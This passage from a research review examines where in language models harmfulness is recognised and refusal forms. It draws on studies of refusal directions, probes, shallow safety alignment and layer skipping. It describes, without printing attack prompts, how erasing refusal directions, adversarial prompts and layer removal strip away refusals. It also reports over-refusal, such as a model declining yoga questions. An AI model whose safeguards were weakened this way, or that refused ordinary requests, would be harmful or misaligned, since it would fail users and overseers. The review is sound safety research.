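Here $H$ is the set of harmful instructions, $B$ the set of harmless ones, and $h_{\ell,i}(x)$ the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $i$. The positions are those of the fixed chat-template tokens that follow the user's instruction and mark the start of the model's turn. Each pair of layer and position gives one candidate. Arditi and colleagues kept the candidate that most affected refusals on a separate set of prompts while changing the model's other behaviour little.

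They then changed the activations to test whether the models used this direction to refuse. Adding it at a single layer made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Erasing the direction from all activations sharply reduced refusals on 100 harmful instructions.

The experiment provides less evidence about depth. Arditi and colleagues erased the direction at every layer, so the result does not show at which layers it was necessary. Because the harmful prompts were nearly always the ones the models refused, a direction computed from the averages could represent harmfulness, refusal or both.

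### Recognising harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished recognising harm from deciding to refuse by studying harmful requests that a model wrongly accepted and harmless ones that it wrongly refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations for an accepted harmful request resembled those for other harmful requests, but at the last token of the chat template they resembled those for other accepted requests. The activations at the earlier token therefore reflected whether the request was harmful, and those at the later token reflected whether the model was about to refuse.

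In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only around 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and it had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request such as making a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

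In an online discussion of the work, a reader objected that "No" is an answer to the question, not a refusal. Zhao and colleagues agreed that the refusal direction may directly produce words that express refusal, which is shallower than a decision to decline. The objection does not affect the result for the harmfulness direction, which did change the model's answer about harm.

Zhao and colleagues also found that some adversarial prompts suppressed the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed strong. Training a model to accept harmful instructions likewise left its harmfulness signal largely unchanged. A compressed model that stops refusing rare harms may therefore still recognise them, and its refusal rate alone would not show whether recognition or refusal had failed.

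The two positions are at different points in the text, and the tokens at both pass through every layer. Finding harmfulness at one position and refusal at the other therefore does not show that refusal happens in later layers.

### Refusal takes shape late

Zhou and colleagues had already found signs of a later stage in 2024. They applied the logit lens to the chat version of Llama-2-7B and saw words with a positive tone for harmless requests and a negative tone for harmful ones, around layers 16 to 24 of 32. In later layers, the opening of an answer or a refusal replaced these words. The base model did not show this pattern.

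Weng and colleagues measured this stage more precisely. They defined a refusal score for any point in the residual stream by comparing tokens typical of refusing, $R$, with tokens typical of complying, $C$:

$$S(h) = \log\sum_{r\in R} e^{z_r(h)} - \log\sum_{c\in C} e^{z_c(h)}$$

where $z_v(h)$ is the score that the logit lens gives token $v$. A module's contribution is the change in $S$ when the module adds its output. Subtracting the average change for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones leaves the part that responds to harm.

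The final quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of the MLPs' positive contributions in base models and 64% in safety-trained models. An even spread across layers would give 25%. The MLPs' net contribution was higher in the safety-trained model in all 18 pairs.

The logit lens is unreliable at early layers, so it could make refusal seem to arise in later layers than it does. But Weng and colleagues applied the same lens to the base models and found no concentration in the final layers, so the lens alone does not explain the difference. Their use of differently formatted prompts for the two kinds of model is a bigger concern. When they used the same input and position for six pairs of models, the MLP contributions still grew stronger in every pair, but their distribution across layers varied between models.

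In a further experiment, changing the output of earlier attention modules shifted the final refusal score, and resetting the later MLPs to their original outputs removed much of the shift. So the later MLPs carry at least part of the signal from recognition to refusal.

Howard and colleagues' results on individual words are consistent with this. They followed 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B, all of which began "I'm sorry, but I". In all 17, "sorry" first reached the top rank at layer 22 or 23. "Sorry" is common and easy to guess after "I'm", yet it became readable about as late as a content word. This was also a logit-lens reading, and Howard and colleagues point out that it does not show where the model decides to refuse.

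The angle between the two directions also changes with depth. In *HARC* (2026), the harmfulness and refusal directions of Llama-3.1-8B were closest in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late ones, and the general structure recurred in five model families. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes a multilingual model in which the difference between harmful and harmless prompts peaked at layer 9. The change that accompanied refusal was almost at right angles to this difference and kept growing until layer 18, the output layer. When the researchers added the harm direction at layer 10, its effect faded before the output. Adding such a direction did cause refusals in Zhao and colleagues' models, so a harm signal is not equally effective in every model.

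Some models pass the text through the same layers several times, so early and late computation can be compared across passes. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) tested three such models. Probes trained after a single pass separated harmful from harmless prompts with scores of 0.960 to 0.982, compared with 0.982 to 0.989 at full depth. The refusal direction took more passes to stabilise in two of the models, where the full-depth direction scored only 0.880 and 0.887 when applied after one pass. In the third it scored 0.966, and that model also retained its refusals best when it ran fewer passes.

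A harm signal may need to arrive before a certain layer to be useful. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) erased the harm direction at one layer at a time on 200 adversarial prompts that models would normally refuse.

| Layer where they erased the harm direction | Refusal rate, Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal rate, OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 93.0% |
| Layer 4 | 89.0% | 90.5% |
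| Layer where the signal rises fastest (typically 14 to 18) | 61.0% | 58.5% |
| Layer 30 | 88.0% | 86.5% |

Li and Harris could already read harmfulness at layer 16, with an AUROC of 0.946, and found that a single later layer could decide the outcome. The models had apparently made most of their use of this signal by layer 30.

Results from different models suggest that, in a 32-layer model, signs of harm are readable within the first ten layers, the model relies on them most around the middle, and the words of the refusal form in roughly the last eight. Every refusal needs those last layers, whatever the topic, so the lateness of refusal is not enough to support Premise 2. The premise also requires the model to recognise a rare harm so late that few layers remain to turn recognition into refusal.

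### The first words of the reply

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared base models with their safety-trained versions and found that safety training had mostly changed how a reply starts. Given 330 harmful instructions, the chat version of Llama-2-7B began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The paper also measured the KL divergence between the base and chat models' predictions at each token of pre-written harmful answers to the same instructions. The divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for the rest.

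Even without safety training, a model rarely gives a harmful reply if the reply starts with a refusal. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions. When Qi and colleagues made its replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For Gemma-7B it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models learn from their training text that "I cannot" is rarely followed by the thing refused.

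Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment and attribute it to what training rewards. People rarely write examples in which a reply starts to help and then refuses, so supervised training gives a model little practice at stopping midway. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises it for handling one badly.

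Refusal that is shallow in this sense can still depend on late layers. Weng and colleagues found both patterns together in six reasoning models from the Qwen family. The MLPs contributed little to the refusal score a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the written reasoning, but their median contribution rose to 16.8 at the start of the answer. With reasoning switched off, it was 13.9.

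This combination makes compression worrying, because an error at a few tokens in a few late layers could change the whole reply, whether the harm is common or rare.

### Does recognition depend on how common the topic is?

Some evidence suggests that models recognise different harms at different depths. Mohammad and Bayazıt recorded the first layer at which each prompt's harm signal passed a high threshold. The table gives the averages for two models.

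| Kind of request | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prompts | 7.4 | 5.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Hate speech | 10.8 | 9.4 |
| Cyberattack | 11.3 | 10.2 |
| Sexual content | 12.7 | 11.9 |
| Direct harmful request | 14.2 | 13.1 |
| Social stereotypes | 19.4 | 21.3 |

Depth varies a lot, but rarity doesn't explain the order. Stereotypes are not rare in ordinary text, yet they crossed the threshold last. Mohammad and Bayazıt suggest that such harms are diffuse and implicit, so one direction captures them poorly. Adversarial prompts crossed the threshold before plain harmful requests, which is odd because they often hide their purpose. The direction may partly detect their style. A type of harm could also appear late just because it was scarce in the data used to fit the directions.

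*Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026) split Llama-3.1-8B's activations into interpretable features and measured those related to harm at layers 3, 7, 11 and 15. Features for drugs and phishing were already strong at layer 7, whereas malware stood out at layer 15. However, Shah and colleagues trained probes for 55 narrow types of harm, including employment scams and weapons, and found that accuracy tended not to vary by type. They had only ten prompts for each type, so they could easily have missed a modest difference.

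Howard and colleagues' scores were not higher for larger categories either. At layer 22, suicide and self-harm scored 0.949 with 38 test prompts, and violence scored 0.904 with 175. However, the size of a category in a safety dataset is a poor guide to how often the topic appears in a model's training text. The categories are also broad. Violence includes both kitchen knives and obscure nerve agents, and an average over the category would hide any difference between them.

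No published study appears to report separately how deep in the network models recognise common and rare harms. *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, a LessWrong post, comes close because OLMo's developers publish its training text, so anyone can count how often a topic appears. But the post takes the directions for all types of harm from the same layer, so it cannot compare depths.

A suitable experiment would start by sorting several hundred specific dangers by how often they appear in the training text and, separately, in the safety data. Researchers would pair each harmful request with a harmless one that names the same danger, such as a question about its history, so that a probe could not succeed by detecting the topic. The names of common and rare dangers would need similar numbers of tokens, and the requests about them would need the same wording.

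They would then train a probe at every layer and test it on dangers that were absent from its training set. If $A_\ell(T)$ is the AUROC at layer $\ell$ for a group of topics $T$, and $A_{\max}(T)$ is the group's best score at any layer, the recognition depth could be

$$d(T) = \frac{1}{L}\,\min\{\ell : A_\ell(T) - 0.5 \ge 0.9\,(A_{\max}(T) - 0.5)\}$$

Measuring each group against its own best score avoids counting a topic as late just because the model recognises it poorly at every layer. The best scores would have to be reported with the depths, since depth is meaningless for a danger the model never recognises. A probe trained only on common dangers might fail on rare ones because the model represents them in a different direction, so the probes would also need training on both.

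Because a probe cannot show what information a model uses, the last step would be to copy activations from the harmful request into its harmless partner, one layer at a time, and find the layer at which the model begins to refuse. This is called patching. Researchers could run the whole experiment twice, once with only the name of the substance and once with a plain cue such as "poison" beside it. If premise 2 is right, recognition and refusal should both come later for rare names, even with the cue. If the delay disappears with the cue, the model can refuse without working out what the rare name refers to.

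## Do rare and common harms share one refusal mechanism?

If a general sign of danger is enough to trigger a refusal, one mechanism could serve every topic, and a request involving a rare harm would only have to activate it. But a model might learn a separate mechanism for each topic, such as one for malware and another for hate speech. Rare topics could then have weak mechanisms or none, which would make premise 2 easier to defend.

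### Many directions with similar effects

Arditi and colleagues computed their refusal direction from many kinds of harmful request together, which would have hidden differences between topics. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of eleven categories of request in three models. Some categories covered dangerous requests, such as help with crime, while others covered requests that models decline for different reasons, such as incomplete questions. Pairs of directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, so they overlapped but were clearly different.

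Adding any of these directions had much the same effect on how often Gemma-2-9B refused. On a test set where it refused half of the harmful and half of the harmless prompts without an added direction, every direction made it refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones. The replies differed mainly in wording. Some directions produced warnings about illegality, and others produced claims that the model lacked the necessary ability.

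Erasing a direction gave less uniform results. Joad and colleagues tested this on harmful prompts that each model normally refused. Erasing the hate-speech direction removed between 0.4% and 19.1% of these refusals, depending on the model, while erasing a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven categories removed 69.5% to 87.1%. A direction from one category probably combines refusal with the topic itself, and mixing many topics averages the topic out. But they also report that erasing a general safety direction made refusals collapse across the safety categories. That is hard to reconcile with the low single-category figures, so the size of the shared component remains uncertain.

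Joad and colleagues also split the activations into interpretable features. A small core of features was active in many categories of refusal, while a larger number, such as those for legal disclaimers, appeared in only one or a few. A rare harm could therefore trigger a refusal through the core even if the model had no features for that harm.

Topic features can also contribute to refusal. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, an online post about the small model Gemma-2-2B, describes three borderline prompts that the model normally answered. For a prompt about a laboratory experiment, strengthening an "infectious disease" feature made the model refuse, and the refusal mentioned that topic. "Infectious disease" is a broad concept, so an obscure pathogen could activate the feature even if the model had learned little else about the organism.

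Other results suggest that the routes to refusal are partly separate. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found that removing features linked to one category of request in Gemma-2-9B selectively reduced refusals in that category, and that the important layers differed between the two categories it studied. But one category was requests to reveal the system prompt (the hidden instructions a developer gives a model), which are quite unlike requests about dangerous topics.

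A model can have several refusal directions without having one for each topic. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found groups of up to five perpendicular directions whose positive combinations all strengthened refusal. Some of these directions may be redundant. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, by Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, studied refusal features in two models and found some that stayed inactive until the researchers suppressed earlier ones. Such backup features would make refusals harder to break, but nobody seems to have checked whether rare harms activate as many of them as common harms do.

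### General and topic-specific signs of harm

The same question applies to the earlier step of recognising harm. Shah and colleagues trained probes for 55 types of harm and found that a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation among the probes at all but one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. This is weaker evidence for a general harm signal than it appears, because every probe used harmless examples from the same general-purpose dataset. Part of the shared direction could simply separate that dataset from the harmful one.

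Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, used a better comparison. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on a similar topic and in similar wording. For each of eleven categories, the average difference between the two gave a category harm vector $v_c$. Pairs from all the categories together gave a general harm vector $v_g$. They then removed the general part from each category vector:

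$$\tilde v_c = v_c - (v_c\cdot \hat v_g)\,\hat v_g$$

where $\hat v_g$ is the general vector scaled to length 1. The remainder, $\tilde v_c$, is at right angles to general harm and contains only what is specific to the category.

To test whether this remainder carried information about harm, they added it while a model judged whether a harmless request could be dangerous. The remainders for hate speech and adult content often changed the answer to yes. Those for physical harm and privacy had smaller effects, and those for fraud and malware had little or none. The order of the categories by effect size was nearly the same in all three models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

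The effect on refusals was less consistent. In Qwen2.5-7B, the hate-speech remainder increased judgements of harm by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of harmless requests. The illegal-activity remainder increased judgements of harm by only 5.1 points but made the model refuse 7.1% of harmless requests. A topic-specific signal can therefore affect what a model judges harmful with little effect on what it refuses.

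Park and colleagues also found that adding a category remainder at one layer usually moved activations in later layers closer to the general harm direction, although the remainder itself contained none of it. Later layers may therefore convert topic-specific evidence into a general signal. If refusal of rare harms relied on this conversion more than refusal of common harms, removing the layers that perform it would weaken refusal of rare harms more. But the added vectors were large, up to 60% of the length of the activation, and ordinary prompts may not produce anything similar.

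These signals may also develop together during training. *harmfulness directions in olmo 1* reports that the directions for different types of harm changed together, which suggests a general shift in how the model represents harm. The types were broad, so a direction for an obscure harm could still develop later.

### Producing harmful content is a different mechanism

The clearest evidence of sharing across harm types concerns how models write harmful answers. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for individual weights that a model needs for this. They took 412 harmful requests with harmful answers and gave each weight $W_{ij}$ the score

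$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal L(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right], \qquad \mathcal L(x) = -\log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{request})$$

A negative score means setting the weight to zero should make the harmful answer less likely. Orgad and colleagues selected the weights with the most negative scores, excluded any that were also important for ordinary tasks, and set the rest to zero. They removed 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Harmfulness fell sharply under most of the attacks they tried, while most general abilities changed little. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect.

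They then tested whether different harms depended on the same weights. For example, they selected weights using malware requests, excluded any request that also involved privacy, and measured the effect on privacy violations. Harmful output fell substantially for almost every pair of categories they tested. The weights selected for different harms also overlapped considerably, but hardly overlapped with those selected for trivia questions.

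Safety training seems to make these weights easier to separate from the rest of the model. For one type of attack, the table shows the largest reduction in harmfulness that Orgad and colleagues achieved while the model lost at most 5 percentage points of accuracy on trivia questions.

| Model | Before instruction or safety training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.5% | 92.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 37.1% | 99.1% |
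| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.5% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 18.3% | 65.5% |

The Qwen model already refused many requests before this training, which may explain its high starting figure. Mistral's later version had been trained to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training. With refusal also disabled, the reduction was only 12.2% in Mistral but still 82.3% in Llama. In OLMo, the reduction rose from 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 83.1% after preference training. Safety training therefore seems to change more than refusal.

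But these weights help a model write harmful content. After Orgad and colleagues removed them, the models could still refuse harmful requests and explain why they were dangerous. The sets of weights they identified for writing, refusing, detecting and explaining harmful content hardly overlapped. So a shared mechanism for producing harmful answers doesn't prove that refusals share one.

Orgad and colleagues localised refusal to a short run of consecutive layers, while harmful generation depended on weights spread more widely. Losing those layers could weaken refusals while leaving much of the model's ability to answer harmful requests, but this would apply to common harms as well as rare ones.

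### Can a model refuse topics it did not practise refusing?

A more direct test is to train a model to refuse requests on one topic and see how it responds to requests on others. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse manipulative political requests, such as those for propaganda, then tested it on three broad collections of harmful prompts.

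| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, harmful political requests | 9.47% | 84.75% |
| Unsafe-response rate, broader harms | 26.26% | 0.14% |
| Over-refusal on XSTest | 2.00% | 74.00% |

Refusal clearly spread far beyond politics, but it also spread to harmless prompts that look dangerous. The model may have learned little more than to refuse most things that look sensitive. This fits Joad and colleagues' finding that adding any refusal direction increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts.

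Blanket caution may not explain all of the transfer. López-Ávila and colleagues mixed harmless requests into a different version of the training. Over-refusal fell to 5.2% when the example answers came from the model itself, compared with 15.2% when they came from elsewhere. The unsafe-response rate on the broader harms rose only modestly.

The starting model, Qwen3-8B, already avoided unsafe answers to about three-quarters of the broader prompts, so the political examples may have strengthened refusals it had already learned. The experiment shows that a model can refuse topics missing from its latest safety data if it understands them from elsewhere. It doesn't show how a model handles dangers that are rare in both its safety training and its training text.

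### How a shared mechanism can leave rare harms with a weak signal

Even if every topic uses the same refusal mechanism, some topics may activate it more strongly. The mix of topics in safety training could cause this. If topic $T$ makes up a share $p_T$ of the refusal examples and has an average loss $\mathcal L_T$, training minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{refusal}} = \sum_T p_T\,\mathcal L_T$$

In a set of 4,000 safety prompts, like the one in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, a topic that makes up 0.1% of the set has four examples. The model could handle all four badly and still have a low average loss. Whether it refused requests on that topic would depend mainly on how closely they resembled the more common requests.

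The refusal margin is how strongly a model favours refusing over complying on a given prompt. As a simplification, suppose it is the sum of a general harm signal $g$ and a topic-specific signal $s$, minus a threshold $b$:

$$m(x) = g(x) + s(x) - b$$

Suppose a model refuses a request when its harm signals add up to more than 2.5. A common harm and a rare one both produce a general signal of 3, but only the common one also produces a topic-specific signal, of 2. The model refuses both, with margins of 2.5 and 0.5. A disturbance that lowers both margins by 1 leaves the common harm at 1.5 but moves the rare one to −0.5, so the model answers the rare request. The two refusals can use exactly the same layers, so this would support the version of the hypothesis about weak signals but not the version about depth.

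Training against over-refusal could have a similar effect. If it raised the threshold to 3.5, the model would answer the rare request even before compression, so compression could not be the cause of the missing refusal.

Developers rarely publish a full count of the topics in their safety data, but the available evidence suggests that the mix is uneven. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) sorted ten earlier safety datasets into 44 categories and found that fraud and system intrusion were heavily over-represented, while self-harm and animal-related crimes were under-represented. Such datasets are only a rough guide to what developers train on. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes making training data by turning harmful web pages into conversations with refusals. Data made this way would probably have the same mix of topics as the web, so dangers that people seldom write about would also be rare in the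 safety examples.

Filtering can remove more examples. In López-Ávila and colleagues' first attempt to generate refusals, 19.88% of the harmful prompts produced no acceptable refusal, so a standard pipeline would have dropped them. Repeated attempts reduced this share to 0.20%. If prompts about unfamiliar harms are among those that fail most often, a standard pipeline would discard the examples the model most needs.

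Some developers adjust the mix of examples. *DT-Guard* (2026), which describes a separate model for screening content, limited the most common of nine risk categories and kept sparse ones. But balancing broad categories does not balance the topics within them. A category for illegal activities could have thousands of examples about common drugs and none about an obscure one.

Evidence that uneven data leads to uneven protection is limited. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 models and found weaker protection against attacks on disabled people than against attacks on prominent racial and religious groups. The worst case was the small model Airavata, which gave harmful answers to 8.99% of toxic prompts about mental disability. The audit did not test whether training data caused the gap. Scarce data also does not always predict poor recognition, since Howard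 and colleagues' probes detected self-harm, one of the under-represented topics, better than violence.

### Refusing and answering safely

A model can handle a dangerous request by refusing it or by giving a safe answer. Al Hasan and Biswas counted both separately from unsafe answers and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often models refused harmless prompts and how often they answered harmful ones unsafely. In one test, Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts but gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the harmful ones. Qwen2.5-7B refused 0.8% of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of the harmful ones.

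Refusing a malicious request and warning someone about a danger require different knowledge. If someone asks how to poison a relative with a rarely prescribed drug, the word "poison" and the evident intent are enough for the model to refuse, even if it has never encountered the drug. But a patient might ask, with no malicious intent, whether it is safe to take the same drug with a common antibiotic. If the combination is dangerous, a general harm signal isn't enough for a correct warning, because the model has to know about that particular interaction.

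The model does have a fallback, which is to admit that it doesn't know and suggest asking a pharmacist. If $k$ is the chance that the model recalls the interaction, and $q$ is the chance that it gives a cautious reply when it doesn't, then the share of safe replies is

$$S = k + (1-k)\,q$$

assuming that a model that recalls the fact always uses it correctly. Suppose compression reduces $k$ from 60% to 40%. If the model is cautious 90% of the time when it lacks the fact, safe replies fall only from 96% to 94%. If it is cautious only 10% of the time, they fall from 64% to 46%. The loss of the fact is the same in both cases, but the second model often fills the gap with reassurance.

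This caution may use some of the same mechanisms as safety refusals. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared refusals due to lack of knowledge with refusals due to harm. The two shared a commitment to refuse, and the features that distinguished them emerged sharply in the final layers. But a model will use this fallback only if it detects that its knowledge is inadequate, and a question about an obscure interaction between two drugs with ordinary-looking names may give no sign of that.

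Newer training methods discourage falling back on a vague warning. The reward that Yuan and colleagues describe multiplies safety by helpfulness, so a vague warning scores lower than a specific and correct one. This benefits users when the model can answer correctly, but it also makes more of the model's safe behaviour depend on detailed knowledge.

Some refusals also depend on a rare fact. One of Park and colleagues' harmful prompts is a request for a plan to grow illegal cannabis in a hidden indoor operation, and its harmless counterpart is about heirloom tomatoes. If the request named an obscure plant and left out the word "illegal", a correct refusal would depend on what the model had learned about that plant. Premise 2 therefore applies to refusals when only a rare name or fact makes the request dangerous, but it fails when the wording reveals the danger. For safe answers, it applies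 whenever the correct advice depends on a rare fact, so the hypothesis is stronger for safe answers than for refusals.

Losing a rare fact also makes a model less useful to malicious users but riskier for honest ones. When Orgad and colleagues removed weights that supported factual recall, the models' ability to produce harmful content fell roughly in proportion. A compressed model that has lost information about an obscure drug is less able to help a poisoner, but also less likely to warn a patient.

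## Early exit, layer skipping and layer removal

Omitting layers is a more direct test of whether refusal needs them than any lens or probe, because the model has to reply without them. Early exit, layer skipping and layer removal should damage refusals of rare harms most if those refusals depend on late layers. However, the three methods often omit different layers, so the evidence each one gives about depth depends on which layers it omits.

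### How each method chooses layers

An early-exit system needs a rule for when to stop. *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025) describes a common design in which small classifiers at intermediate layers let easy inputs leave early. CALM instead stops at the first layer $\ell$ where the model's confidence in its next token, $c_\ell$, reaches a threshold $\lambda$:

$$\ell^* = \min\{\ell : c_\ell \ge \lambda\}$$

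A lower confidence threshold saves more computation. Tokens predicted with low confidence go through more layers, which could help with rare words. But a model can predict the first word of a harmful answer with high confidence, and the rule would then stop the computation early.

The simplest early-exit rule stops at the same layer for every token. *Adaptive Layer-skipping in Pre-trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and Yan, 2025) tested this rule on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the step in which later layers normally check and correct the early-exit text turned off.

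| Test (score out of 100) | All 32 layers | Without the last 4 | Without the last 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 67.3 | 65.9 | 65.0 |
| School mathematics | 67.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Questions about a passage | 78.4 | 35.0 | 4.9 |

The shortened model could still pick the right answer on a multiple-choice exam but could hardly write out a solution, where each wrong token also makes later errors more likely. Cutting off this model's last layers to see which refusals disappear, the most literal test of the hypothesis, would therefore mostly measure its failure to write coherent text.

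FlexiDepth, the method that Luo and colleagues developed, puts a router in each of the last 16 layers. The router gives every token a score $g$ between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, the token passes through the layer. Otherwise it bypasses attention, and a much smaller network, the adapter, replaces the MLP. The layer still stores the information that later tokens need in order to attend to the skipped one. The original model stays frozen, and training adjusts the routers and adapters to minimise

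$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{lm}} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\sum_{\ell} g_t^{\ell}\Big)^2$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{lm}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next token, $T$ is the number of tokens, and the second term penalises each token for the layers it uses. The training data is a general collection of conversations, and the loss has no term for safety. The trained model used about 22 layers per token to copy a paragraph and about 30 to continue one. It also used fewer layers for fixed phrases, and most refusals begin with a fixed phrase.

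*DiffSkip* (Luo, Wang and Yan, 2025) skips only the MLPs, again in the upper half of the model. The router skips an MLP depending on how much the preceding attention layer changed the token's representation, and training penalises computation more heavily on predictable tokens. Weng and colleagues found that late MLPs supply much of the push towards refusal, so DiffSkip can skip modules that refusal seems to use.

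Layer removal requires a ranking before the model runs. ShortGPT ranks layers by Block Influence:

$$\mathrm{BI}_\ell = 1-\mathbb E\left[\frac{h_{\ell-1}\cdot h_\ell}{\lVert h_{\ell-1}\rVert\,\lVert h_\ell\rVert}\right]$$

ShortGPT scores each layer as one minus the cosine similarity between its input and output, averaged over a sample of text. A layer that barely changes the direction of the vector scores close to 0, and ShortGPT deletes the layers with the lowest scores. *SimDiff* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that relying on cosine similarity alone can make some models collapse unpredictably. The method also poses a safety risk, because a layer that matters only for harmful requests will look unimportant if the sample contains few of them.

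### Unsafe answers after skipping

Li and Harris compared these methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the model WildGuard to judge the replies. They tested disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, harmful requests from StrongREJECT and harmless prompts from XSTest. They also recorded how many WildJailbreak replies became repetitive loops. LaCo merges layers instead of deleting them.

| Version | Unsafe, WildJailbreak | Unsafe, StrongREJECT | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest | Replies stuck in a loop |
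|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 layers | 8.33% | 0.32% | 4.40% | 0% |
| FlexiDepth | 41.67% | 1.60% | 12.00% | 4.17% |
| DiffSkip | 31.25% | 2.24% | 12.00% | 91.67% |
| LaCo (24 layers) | 41.67% | 25.88% | 46.40% | 88.54% |
| ShortGPT (24 layers) | 60.42% | 73.16% | 76.80% | 97.92% |

The WildJailbreak rates are all consistent with a sample of 96 prompts, which would mean the full model answered 8 unsafely, FlexiDepth 40, DiffSkip 30 and ShortGPT 58. With so few prompts, FlexiDepth's rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The rise from 8 unsafe answers to 40 is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between FlexiDepth and DiffSkip could be.

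The StrongREJECT rates are consistent with 313 prompts, the size of that collection's undisguised set. On that count, unsafe answers rose from 1 to 5 with FlexiDepth and to 7 with DiffSkip. FlexiDepth multiplied unsafe answers by five on both collections, but the unsafe-answer rate rose by 33 percentage points on the disguised prompts and only 1.3 on the undisguised ones.

One explanation is that the full model probably has a large refusal margin on plain requests and a small one on disguised requests. Requests about rare harms could fail in the same way as disguised ones if their margins are also small. Li and Harris did not compare margins between the two collections, so this is a guess.

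Layer skipping can also make a model respond unsafely to plain requests. Li and Harris also tested Router-Tuning, a method for choosing which parts of Qwen2.5-7B to run. When it skipped whole layers, the unsafe-response rate on StrongREJECT rose from 1.92% to 69.01%. The model still solved school mathematics about as well as before, and it got stuck in a loop on only 2% of the WildJailbreak prompts. Its score on a commonsense test rose, though, so the training may have changed more than which layers ran.

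### Lost refusals or broken text?

ShortGPT's results are hard to interpret as a loss of refusal. The model solved only 2% of the school mathematics problems, and its replies to WildJailbreak averaged 1,014 tokens, with a limit of 1,024. It also refused more than three-quarters of the harmless XSTest prompts while giving unsafe replies to a similar share of the plain harmful ones. A model that wrote normally but had lost its refusals would answer both kinds of prompt. WildGuard classified text that was mostly repetition, so some of its labels may be unreliable.

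DiffSkip also got stuck in loops on 95% of the mathematics problems, but it still solved 63% of them. It apparently gives a proper answer and then fails to stop, so its safety results are more meaningful than one would expect from the loop rate.

FlexiDepth provides clearer evidence that refusals can weaken while other abilities survive. It seldom looped, and its scores fell by less than 2 points on exam questions and less than 5 on mathematics. Luo and colleagues reported that it matched the original model's average performance on six tests while skipping a quarter of the layers, but none of those tests measured refusal.

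FlexiDepth refused more of the harmless XSTest prompts than the full model did, so it had not simply become more likely to answer. It refused 5.5% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, which look like attacks, compared with 21.9% for the full model. It had become less likely to refuse elaborate prompts in general, whether or not they were harmful.

The damage may come from skipping very few layers. *Average-Depth Variable Execution via Request-Local Token Routing* (2026) found that FlexiDepth's official 8-billion-parameter version runs 89% of its layers on average, so it skips three or four per token. If Li and Harris used a similar version, skipping that few layers was enough to multiply unsafe answers. The official version also took 1.9% longer per token than running every layer. On WildJailbreak, FlexiDepth needed more total computation than the full model, because harmful answers are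 much longer than refusals.

### Reading the request and writing the reply

A model first processes the whole prompt (prefill), then writes the reply one token at a time (decoding). Li and Harris restored every layer that FlexiDepth would have skipped in one or both phases.

| Phase with all layers restored | Unsafe, WildJailbreak | Unsafe, HarmBench | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
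| Neither | 41.67% | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| Reading the prompt | 9.6% | 5.0% | 27.6% |
| Writing the reply | 36.4% | 13.2% | 4.8% |
| Both | 7.6% | 5.0% | 7.2% |

The three lower WildJailbreak rates fit a sample of 250 prompts, but the starting rate of 41.67% does not, so it must come from a different sample. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two phases, where restoring layers during reading left 24 unsafe answers and restoring them during writing left 91.

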